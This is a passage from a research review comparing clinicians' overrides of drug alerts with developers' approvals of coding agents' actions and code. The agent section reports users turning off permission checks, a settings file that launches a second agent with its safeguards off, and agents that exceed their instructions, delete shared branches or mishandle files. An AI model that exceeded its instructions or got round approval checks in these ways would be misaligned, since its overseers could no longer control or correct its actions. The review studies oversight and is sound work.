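Wang and colleagues used the habit equation to calculate each doctor's habit strength from earlier clicks. When a doctor's habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81 percent higher, depending on the assumed learning rate.

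A doctor's past dismissals could predict later ones without causing them. For example, some doctors may dismiss the alert every time because they regard catheters as another team's responsibility. Wang and colleagues attributed about 72 percent of the unexplained variation in dismissals to characteristics of the doctors.

They dealt with this by comparing each doctor's responses with that same doctor's other responses, which removes constant differences between doctors but not the effect of a decision that lasts a few days. Suppose a doctor decides to leave a patient's catheter to a colleague, then opens the record eight times that week and dismisses the alert each time. Measured habit strength rises with every dismissal, although the doctor made only one decision. On average, a doctor saw the alert about eight times for one patient. Wang and colleagues adjusted for how many alerts a doctor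 had received about the patient, but they couldn't tell from that number what the doctor had decided.

The New York clinics show the same pattern. When clinicians overrode the first reminder of a given type for a patient, they overrode 87.9 percent of the repeats, compared with 51.9 percent when they had accepted the first. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9 and 58.4 percent. Habit could explain the difference, but clinicians could also have had a good reason to override that still applied, such as the patient tolerating both drugs well.

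A hospital could settle this with an experiment in which it stops showing the alert to a random half of its doctors for a month, then shows it to all of them, for new patients only. If dismissing an alert makes the next dismissal more likely, the doctors who had a break should dismiss fewer alerts when it returns. If dismissals only reflect what doctors think of the alert, the break should make little difference.

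### Responses over months

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, examined whether doctors responded less often to an alert over 36 weeks. The alert asked 178 doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent.

Sources differ on how quickly the response rate fell. Embi and Leonard's abstract gives a fall of 2.7 percent per "time period". Ancker and colleagues describe this as a weekly fall, while Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* gives the period as two weeks. Two weeks fits the results much better. Over 36 weeks, a fall of 2.7 percent every two weeks would take a response rate of 50 percent down to about 31 percent, whereas the same fall every week would take it down to 19 percent.

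The share of alerts that led to a referral fell further, from about 33 percent to 9 percent. Doctors may have been paying less attention, but they may also have been running out of suitable patients. Once a doctor has referred the patients who qualify and are willing, later alerts mostly concern people who don't qualify or have already said no. Embi and Leonard chose at random which doctors would receive the alerts, but they didn't vary how many alerts a doctor received, so the random assignment doesn't help separate these explanations.

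At the Seoul hospital, the override rate began to rise much later, in the twelfth month. Cha and colleagues followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million drug alerts for 18 months, during which the doctors overrode 61.9 percent of the alerts. The rate was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts. Staff turnover can't explain the rise, because the study included only doctors who had prescribed in every month.

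Habit doesn't explain this timing well. In the habit equation, repeated dismissals strengthen the habit fastest at the start, so overrides should rise early and then level off. The Seoul doctors also had no button to press, so they had no dismissal to repeat until it became automatic. They may instead have learned to avoid orders that set off useful warnings, leaving mostly needless alerts to override, but the increase in alerts by then counts against that explanation. Cha and colleagues had no evidence of a major change to the alert rules, but they couldn't exclude one. If the additional alerts were less useful, doctors would have had good reason to override more of them.

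#### Counting every recent alert

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that exposure matters. It examines an alert at UCLA's clinics that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. The alert didn't interrupt doctors, who could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening a link to guidance, or recording what had been done about the depression. The study covers 55,649 visits to 418 doctors between September 2017 and February 2021.

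At first, doctors responded to the depression alert at 50 to 60 percent of visits. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts at the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses to the depression alert then declined gradually over many months. Murad and colleagues counted the alerts, excluding drug alerts, that each doctor had seen in the previous 90 days, and estimated the response rate after adjusting for differences among doctors and among patients.

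| Alerts the doctor saw in the previous 90 days | Adjusted response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% |
| 334 to 720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

The result held when Murad and colleagues compared each doctor only with that same doctor at other times, so it was not simply that less responsive doctors saw more alerts.

Other alerts at the same visit had a smaller effect. The adjusted response rate was 35.2 percent with no others and 29.7 percent with three or more. This suggests that a doctor's experience with alerts over the past few months matters more than the number at a single visit. In the New York study, clinicians with more reminders per visit had probably also seen more reminders in total, so the 30 percent fall that Ancker and colleagues attribute to overload could be partly due to long exposure.

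The UCLA evidence is limited because other things changed as doctors saw more alerts. The depression alert was getting older, and the pandemic later disrupted office visits. The decline began before the pandemic, but the model didn't adjust for calendar date, so it can't fully separate the effect of the number of recent alerts from the effect of time passing.

UCLA's doctors also still noticed patients' needs. The odds of their responding to an alert rose by about 5 percent for each extra point on the depression score, which the alert displayed at the top. Some doctors may have known how depressed a patient was from talking to them, but doctors who ignored all alerts alike would not have responded more often to the severe cases.

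### What would count as fatigue

Several of these studies describe their results as alert fatigue, but they measure acceptance, speed or unchanged orders. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition of fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. That definition used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, so clinicians who receive many alerts would count as fatigued even if they read every one. Only three of the reviews reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

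Ray and colleagues examined reviews rather than original studies, so their finding means that summaries of the field have mostly used the word "fatigue" without a test for it. Original studies may still have defined it in a testable way. Ancker and colleagues, for example, stated in advance that habituation should produce an early peak and then a decline, and looked for that pattern.

Ray and colleagues propose a test for alert fatigue. Researchers would first measure the baseline share of alerts to which clinicians respond appropriately. They would then look for a statistically significant and lasting fall in that share, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal changes in workload. The size of the fall would measure the fatigue. Ray and colleagues say the proposal is still hypothetical and needs testing.

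Fatigue and the override rate can change independently. If clinicians responded appropriately to 80 of every 100 alerts, and a year later to only 60, with no change in patients or workload, that would be fatigue even if the override rate had stayed the same. But if the override rate rose from 80 to 90 percent because the software fired more needless alerts and clinicians correctly overrode them, the increase would not be fatigue.

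None of the studies of changing responses described here passes this test, because none judged whether individual responses were appropriate. Embi and Leonard, Cha and colleagues, and Murad and colleagues all had a baseline and found a later change, but that change could include good decisions as well as careless ones. A hospital that reports a 90 percent override rate as proof of fatigue has even weaker evidence, since it has no baseline.

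Differences between kinds of alert are weaker evidence about whether attention falls. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigued clinicians would override useful and useless alerts at similar rates, so very different rates suggest selective judgement, whether good or bad. Override rates do vary widely, which is some evidence that clinicians don't ignore all alerts alike. Duke clinicians also spent longer on patient-safety pop-ups (a median of 5.2 seconds) than on other pop-ups (2.6 seconds), which points the same way. However, safety pop-ups were rarer and more often required a typed reply or a changed order, which could explain the extra time even if clinicians took no more care over them.

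When most alerts are needless, the proposed measure barely falls even if doctors stop reading alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 drug orders, the software fires 108 alerts, of which 9 are right. A fairly attentive doctor who overrides all 99 false alerts and acts on half of the true ones responds appropriately about 96 percent of the time. A doctor who overrides everything unread does so 92 percent of the time, only four points less. Researchers would see the loss of attention much more clearly if they counted appropriate responses only among the alerts that should have changed an order. Such alerts are rare, so researchers would have to review many records to find enough.

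### Pharmacists' errors on busy shifts

Research on pharmacists who verify doctors' orders avoids some of this difficulty because it counts mistakes the reviewer missed. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* covers the work of 50 hospital pharmacists from July 2011 to June 2012 and reports 92 errors among nearly 1.9 million verified orders, or 4.87 per 100,000. Errors were more common when each pharmacist had more orders to verify.

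Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* reports error rates by workload at the Houston medical centre where the pharmacists worked. They made 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when they verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400. These are probably shifts of the whole department, since 92 errors in a year with three shifts a day is about 8 per 100 shifts.

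Some increase in errors is inevitable, because a pharmacist who checks twice as many orders has twice as many chances to make a mistake. Between the lowest and middle groups, errors more than tripled while the typical number of orders per pharmacist roughly doubled. This suggests pharmacists checked each order less well on busier shifts, as we would expect if they were overloaded. But the number of pharmacists on duty also varied, so the total number of orders may have risen by more than the number per pharmacist.

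This result and the New York finding that workload made no difference could both be true. Orders per shift are a much better measure of how busy someone is than visits per year. The Houston study also measured errors, while the New York study measured acceptance. A hurried clinician might accept as many reminders as before but choose the wrong ones.

The 92 errors came from a voluntary reporting system, which includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to report, so the true rate could be far higher than 4.87 per 100,000. Staff on busy shifts may also have less time to file reports, in which case the real increase in errors with workload is steeper than the recorded increase.

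## Logs from AI agents: what people approve and how it changes

Coding agents, like prescribing software, can log every interruption and the user's answer. Most published figures on approvals come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies offer an automated reviewer to replace approval requests, so evidence that people review badly favors their products. Researchers with no such product have relied on public code repositories, volunteers' session logs and surveys.

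### Commands and plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of approval requests. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7 to 3 per 100 requests. But Anthropic gave no sample size or period for either figure, and the agent and its users changed in between, so the rise is weak evidence that users became less careful.

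Users who check carefully could still approve 97 percent of requests. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous actions approves 99.9 percent. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but still sees the high approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively.

OpenAI's figures for Codex suggest that refusals may rarely be needed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that agents took inside the company. Of these, 720 went beyond Codex's standard limits and would have needed a user's approval. An automated reviewer refused 7 of the 720. If all its decisions were correct, the requests had a positive predictive value of about 1 percent, compared with 8 percent in the drug example. The same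 reviewer stopped 90 percent of the invented test actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions, so a reviewer can approve nearly every request and still stop most of the dangerous ones. Users may not do as well, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their requests.

Claude Code can also write a plan and submit it for approval before it changes any code. Users reject 39 percent of plans, thirteen times the rate for single requests. Users who had stopped reading altogether would not reject that many, so any fatigue must depend on the kind of request.

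Much of the gap arises because plans are more often worth reading than command requests. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted, and objecting at that point keeps the agent from doing the wrong work. Command requests arrive dozens of times a day, may be hard to understand, and usually need no change. Habituation would produce the same gap, because command requests look much alike while every plan is different.

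Reviewing plans carefully doesn't protect anyone from a bad command. In Anthropic's example of an agent deleting shared branches, the user had asked it to "clean up old branches", and most users would approve a plan to do that. The danger was in the command, and users rarely refuse commands. The 39 percent doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans, because a user may reject a plan for missing a feature or choosing the wrong library.

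Logs from outside Anthropic also show users stopping agents at the planning stage. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. In 14.7 percent of user interruptions, the agent's last step was a request to leave planning and start work, although such requests made up only 0.1 percent of all steps. This is partly because the agent waits for an answer at that point, whereas many other steps finish before anyone can react.

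Anthropic's percentages pool all users, and those who ask for plans may be more careful in general. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their code review and their approvals. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent said so, a difference that could be due to chance. So, by their own accounts, developers can review an agent's code carefully and still often approve some of its actions without close review.

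These developers still reviewed some actions more closely than others. Twenty-one percent often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36 percent for requests to use the internet or outside tools. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to skip close review: 70 percent often did so for some type of action, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard of and how closely they reviewed requests.

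### Rules that stop the questions

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because the agent can write a Python script that deletes files and then run it.

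Sixty-two percent of users had either bypassed permission checks or answered "don't ask again" to a shell command. This figure combines sensible choices, such as no longer being asked about `npm test`, with the much riskier choice to turn off all prompts. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions began with the checks off, which is a clearer sign of users bypassing them entirely.

OpenAI found similar habits in its internal traffic, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that began with the word "python". One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards off. In the Boston clinics, a committee decided which drug warnings to cut back, but a programmer can make a much broader exemption alone, with one click in the middle of a task.

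These exemptions also distort the approval rate. One rule replaces hundreds of later decisions, and none of them is logged as an approval. If users exempt mostly routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier, and users should refuse more of them. Users who turn off all requests also drop out of the count, and they are probably among the least patient. Both effects should lower the approval rate, so the 97 percent figure understates the share of actions that run without anyone objecting.

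Users may set a broad rule without trusting the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep the work moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. People file such reports only when something goes wrong, so the counts don't measure how often blanket approval leads to damage.

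### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

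Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve more actions automatically because they oversee the agent differently. They let it work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Their more frequent interruptions support this reading, since people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

However, interruptions could have increased partly because users who switch to automatic approval can no longer object by refusing requests. Suppose each turn contains five approval requests and a user refuses 3 percent of them. The user then refuses at least one request in about 14 percent of turns. After the switch, interruptions could rise from 5 to 9 percent of turns even as the share of turns with any objection fell. This assumes that Anthropic doesn't count a refusal as an interruption, which is unclear from the study.

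The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions, and that new users approved each action partly because that was the default setting.

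Users seem to interrupt agents mainly to steer the work. Of the five common reasons that Anthropic lists, the top one, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17 percent. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five, although Claude sorted the reasons and the list isn't complete. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command.

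Baumann and colleagues' logs are further evidence that users stay engaged. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, and after about 46 percent of prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The share was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code. Users may still have missed serious mistakes. A code scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves, though the tasks may have differed. The sample also consists of early adopters of one logging tool, and 16 percent of sessions came from the tool's own repository.

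The logs suggest that experienced users haven't stopped watching, but they don't show that watching can replace approval. A user who sees an agent heading in the wrong direction can stop it after a few minutes and lose little, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its general API are irreversible, and notes that software is unusually easy to test before release. Monitoring may therefore work well for most coding but fail for irreversible actions, where approval matters most.

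Anthropic used these findings to advise policymakers against requiring human approval of every action. In February it described experienced users as active monitors, and in August it said that users who answer approval requests click by reflex. The same people could do both, but each description supports the case for a product that asks for approval less often.

### Rising approval of agents' code

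Some agents submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or leave comments. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. None of these reviewers listed an affiliation with a company that makes coding agents. The data came from public records on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, from January to July 2025.

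Approvals rose from 27.9 percent of reviews in the first tenth of each reviewer's history to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of reviewers' histories to 13.5 hours in the second.

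Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload best explains this pattern. In January, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of human ones in the same repositories. By June, the rate for human pull requests had fallen to 29.1 percent, about 10 points below the rate for agents, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But improving agents would produce the same divergence, and all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025.

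They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which seems to be evidence against the explanation that the agents improved. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case experience would lead to better code as well as more approvals.

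The results for individual agents are inconclusive. Approval of GitHub Copilot's work rose by 9.1 percentage points, but the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough that they could be due to chance. Copilot's code may have improved more than the others', or the other groups of reviewers may have been too small to show a change.

The approval rate is also hard to interpret because it counts reviews, and a single pull request can go through several. A reviewer who comments twice before approving has an approval rate of 33 percent. If the code improves and needs only one round of comments, the rate rises to 50 percent, even though the reviewer is just as strict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This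 doesn't suggest that reviewers approve agents' code with little scrutiny, but it doesn't show how their behaviour changed with experience.

The increase in waiting time fits overload better than a reflex, which should make people faster. But waiting time includes the time a pull request sat in a queue, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

A follow-up on the same data weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, found that the length and technical specificity of reviewers' comments stayed about the same over time, as did their likelihood of asking for something concrete. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviewers' histories and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers who commented seem to have kept up their standards, but the comments would look the same if someone read half of the pull requests carefully and approved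 the rest unread.

Improving agents and justified trust explain the rise in approvals at least as well as habituation does. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so to distinguish habituation from the other two explanations, a researcher would have to compare the defects later found in code the same people approved early and late in their histories.

### More reviews, but often by the person who asked

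Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that human review of agents' code became more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), they examined the full pull-request histories of 2,860 public repositories. Over half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By February 2026, the unreviewed share had fallen to about 12 percent, close to the steady 14 percent for pull requests written by humans.

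Agarwal and colleagues present this as the opposite of habituation, but the two studies measure different things. Projects could review more of their agents' pull requests while each reviewer became easier to satisfy. The study periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025 and the fall in unreviewed code mostly came later.

Projects that merged some code unreviewed seem to have chosen what to review based on risk. They skipped review for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 percent of bug fixes. Saving attention for riskier changes is what we would expect under reasoned neglect.

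In the average project, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of the agent's pull requests. For human-written code, the author was the only person in the review discussion on 21.5 percent of pull requests. Independent review is more common for the agent's code than for human-written code if the agent counts as the author, since the developer is then an independent reviewer, but much rarer if the agent counts as a tool and the developer is reviewing their own work. Either way, the developer wants the work finished, as does the user who answers an approval request.

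## Record reviews: whether overrides were right and the stated reasons true

Researchers can't tell from logs whether an override was appropriate, so they read the patient's record. They can also check there whether the doctor's stated reason was true, for example by looking for a blood test the doctor promised to order. This is slow, so most reviews cover a few hundred or a few thousand overrides instead of millions.

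### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers usually agree in advance on what would make an override acceptable for each kind of alert, drawing on treatment guidelines, earlier studies and their own clinical experience. For an allergy alert, they may check whether the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. Typically two reviewers judge each override separately, then settle disagreements by discussion or by consulting a third person.

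Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides in the Boston clinics, eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode interaction alerts most often. A physician and a pharmacist checked the drug pairs against several drug references and classed an override as inappropriate if the pair carried certain serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous heart rhythm. By this test, 338 of the overrides (68.2 percent) were appropriate.

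A pharmacist then searched the records behind those 338 overrides for evidence supporting the doctor's reason. If the doctor had promised to monitor a patient on warfarin, the record had to show an order for a clotting test within three weeks. For methotrexate, which can suppress the bone marrow, the limit was three days. If the doctor had claimed that the patient already tolerated the combination, the patient had to have been taking the newer drug for at least five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose). Of the 338 overrides, 214 met these criteria. So 68 percent of all the overrides reviewed were appropriate if the drug pair only had to be acceptable, but 43 percent were if the records also had to support the doctor's reason.

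Reviewers can see only what somebody wrote down, so a doctor who gave a patient careful advice by phone but didn't record the call will look negligent.

#### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers report agreement between reviewers as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. The studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* report very good agreement, with values from 0.79 to 0.97. But *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports a kappa of only 0.28 for whether emergency doctors in Seoul had responded appropriately.

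When inappropriate responses are rare, two reviewers can agree on most cases and still have a kappa of 0.28, because they often disagree about which responses were inappropriate. Suppose each reviewer judges 92 percent of responses appropriate. They would agree 85 percent of the time by chance, and with a kappa of 0.28 they would actually agree about 89 percent of the time. But of the 8 percent of responses that one reviewer judged inappropriate, the other would judge only about a third inappropriate.

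High agreement shows only that the reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, not that the criteria were right. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) seems to have drawn on the same interaction alerts as Slight and colleagues. The two papers share five authors, cover the same three years and report the same override rate, 60.2 percent. Kappa was above 0.8 in both. Yet the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate was 68 percent in one and, according to the review's table, 12 percent in the other. The review contains some transcription errors, and the 12 percent could be one of them. If it is correct, the difference must come largely from how the researchers chose the overrides and what they required to judge one appropriate.

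### Why an override rate is not an error rate

Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts on about two million drug orders for outpatients. Reviewers judged 53 percent of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by kind of alert. Doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of alerts recommending a change because of a patient's kidney function. Reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 12 percent of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone don't show that doctors handled the allergy alerts much better.

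The review's study-by-study figures vary just as much:

| Kind of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, from the lowest study to the highest |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 57–83% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Older patients | 14–57% |

The review's abstract gives wider ranges for allergy and interaction alerts, apparently because it mistakenly includes two override rates. The zero for interactions comes from a study of overrides in which doctors had marked the warning as inaccurate, so it describes an unusual group. Even without that zero, the range for interactions is too wide for any hospital to safely assume its own overrides were mostly right or mostly wrong.

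Allergy overrides are not always safe either. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that pharmacists in the two Saudi hospitals judged only 62 percent of drug-allergy alert overrides appropriate, and 43 percent of overrides of a separate "new drug allergy" alert.

The Saudi results also show that a higher override rate needn't mean more wrong overrides. Staff there overrode 95.2 percent of alerts, and pharmacists judged 79.5 percent of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most kinds of alert, but almost 80 percent of all alerts were about duplicate drugs. Weighting each kind by its actual frequency raises the appropriate share to about 87 percent, so about 13 of every 100 alerts ended in a wrong override. In the Boston clinics, doctors overrode only 60 percent of interaction alerts, but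 about 19 of every 100 alerts ended in a wrong override. The comparison is rough because the alerts and the criteria differed and because Slight and colleagues sampled the prescribers who overrode most often.

#### Good decisions overall, poor ones where it mattered

Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department, judging both the alerts and the doctors' responses. They found that only 28 alerts (7.3 percent) were relevant to the patient. Doctors responded appropriately to 92.4 percent of all the alerts but heeded only 13 of the 28 relevant ones. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right about 93 percent of the time, because that share of the alerts was irrelevant.

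Park and colleagues also found that the hospital's log undercounted overrides. Their study took place at the same Seoul hospital that Cha and colleagues had studied, where the log counted an alert as heeded if the doctor removed or changed the order. Doctors often entered the same order again within 48 hours. Of the 182 sampled alerts that the log counted as heeded, at least 155 were actually overrides. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the error is probably smaller across the whole hospital, but Cha and colleagues' override rate of 61.9 percent is still likely to be too low.

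Some hospitals have pharmacists check overrides while the patient is still being treated. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of the most severe interaction alerts. Pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2 percent of those recommendations. Almost half of the alerts concerned two kinds of blood thinner prescribed together. The software also checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could warn about drugs the patient would not take at the same time.

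This 3.2 percent is far below the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate in most record reviews. Researchers can count any override that broke a rule, but a pharmacist needs a change worth making before phoning a doctor. Pharmacists may also miss problems, so 3.2 percent could underestimate the share of overrides that needed correcting.

#### The same problem in an approval log

Suppose a coding agent sends a programmer 1,000 approval requests, 2 of them dangerous, and the programmer refuses 30. The approval rate is 97 percent, the same as Anthropic's latest figure for Claude Code. No one can tell from the log whether the 30 refusals include the dangerous requests. The programmer could have refused both dangerous requests and 28 harmless ones, or approved both and refused 30 harmless ones. A programmer who refused 30 requests at random would miss both dangerous ones 94 percent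 of the time.

As with drug alerts, a programmer who caught both dangerous requests would have nearly the same share of right answers (97.2 percent) as one who missed both (96.8 percent). To tell them apart, someone has to find out which requests were dangerous and count how many of those each programmer refused.

### Harm after wrong overrides

The best evidence that wrong overrides matter comes from six intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Pharmacists judged whether 2,448 overrides from 2016 and 2017 were appropriate, and reviewers who didn't know those judgements looked for injuries the drugs might have caused. The review found 16.5 definite or possible injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Patients also spent about two days longer in intensive care after inappropriate overrides.

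The reviewers found 56 of these injuries but considered only 4 to be definitely caused by the drug. The other 52 could have had another cause, such as the illness that had put the patient in intensive care.

The method may also partly explain the sixfold difference. Most of the interaction overrides concerned drugs that can prolong the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms when it is too long. Reviewers considered the patient's QT interval before the drug when judging whether an override was right, and they counted any interval above 500 milliseconds afterwards as an injury. If a patient's interval was already long, the case was therefore more likely to count as both a wrong override and an injury, regardless of the new drug's effect. QT prolongation made up 36 of the 56 injuries. One patient had a QT interval of 535 milliseconds on admission,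 received another drug that can prolong it, and died some days after a cardiac arrest. The reviewers could conclude only that the override was possibly related.

The rates also differed for allergy alerts (11.5 and 0.6 per 100) and kidney alerts (30.8 and 0 per 100). *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), an earlier study in intensive care, also found that injuries were more likely after wrong overrides, but it found only seven injuries, too few to show how much more likely. Together, the studies give good reason to believe that wrong overrides are more dangerous than right ones, but little idea of how many injuries better decisions would prevent.

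An outcome is a poor test of a single decision. Wrong overrides were followed by 16.5 injuries per 100, so more than four in five had no detectable consequence. Appropriate overrides were so much more common that they probably preceded most of the 56 injuries. The same is true of approvals. A programmer makes a mistake by approving a dangerous command, even if it happens to do no damage, but not by approving a sensible one that fails for an unforeseeable reason.

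### What doctors give as their reasons

Most alert systems prompt for a reason during the override, using a menu, a text box or both. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, examined the menus for interaction alerts at ten sites in the United States and found 177 different reasons. Some had nothing to do with interactions. Others let the doctor say that the alert was inaccurate, promise a future action or pass responsibility to someone else, although other staff often could not see which reason the doctor had chosen.

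The most common reasons given for overrides are promises to take a precaution. In the Boston clinics, doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9 percent of overrides, "will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9 percent and "patient has already tolerated combination" for 15.7 percent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that the same two promises were the most common at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, at 33 and 27.1 percent.

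Many overrides have no stated reason. In the two Saudi hospitals with the nonsense entries mentioned earlier, the software required staff to choose a reason from a menu, but one of the choices was "no overridden reason selected". Staff picked it for 37.7 percent of overrides, which met the requirement without giving a reason.

A doctor who gives no reason for an override may still have had one. Boston doctors chose "other" and typed no explanation for 80 of the 496 overrides. Slight and colleagues read the notes and found a possible justification for 70 of them. In 47, the patient had taken the two drugs together before.

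### Whether the promised monitoring took place

Slight and colleagues followed up 121 appropriate overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient. The records showed the monitoring in only 43 cases (35.5 percent). Doctors kept their promises to adjust the dose more often, in 21 of 35 cases. Their claims that the patient had already tolerated the combination were mostly true, with 63 of 78 meeting the half-life test.

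Claims about the past were more reliable than promises, probably because a promise still has to be carried out. A doctor who selects "already tolerated" is reporting the patient's history, but one who selects "will monitor" may sincerely intend to do so and then forget while seeing other patients. The pop-up included an option to order the test, but doctors could override the alert without using it.

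The 35.5 percent could be too high or too low. Patients on warfarin have regular clotting tests, so a routine test could count as a kept promise even if the doctor had forgotten the alert. But a test at an outside laboratory might not appear in the record. Slight and colleagues also sampled the prescribers with the highest override rates, who may be worse than average at following up.

Senior doctors gave less reliable reasons for their overrides. Based on the published percentages, staff physicians' stated reasons were true in about 47 percent of appropriate overrides, compared with about 75 percent for the other prescribers. The senior doctors may have known which patients could safely go without the test, or they may have been busier.

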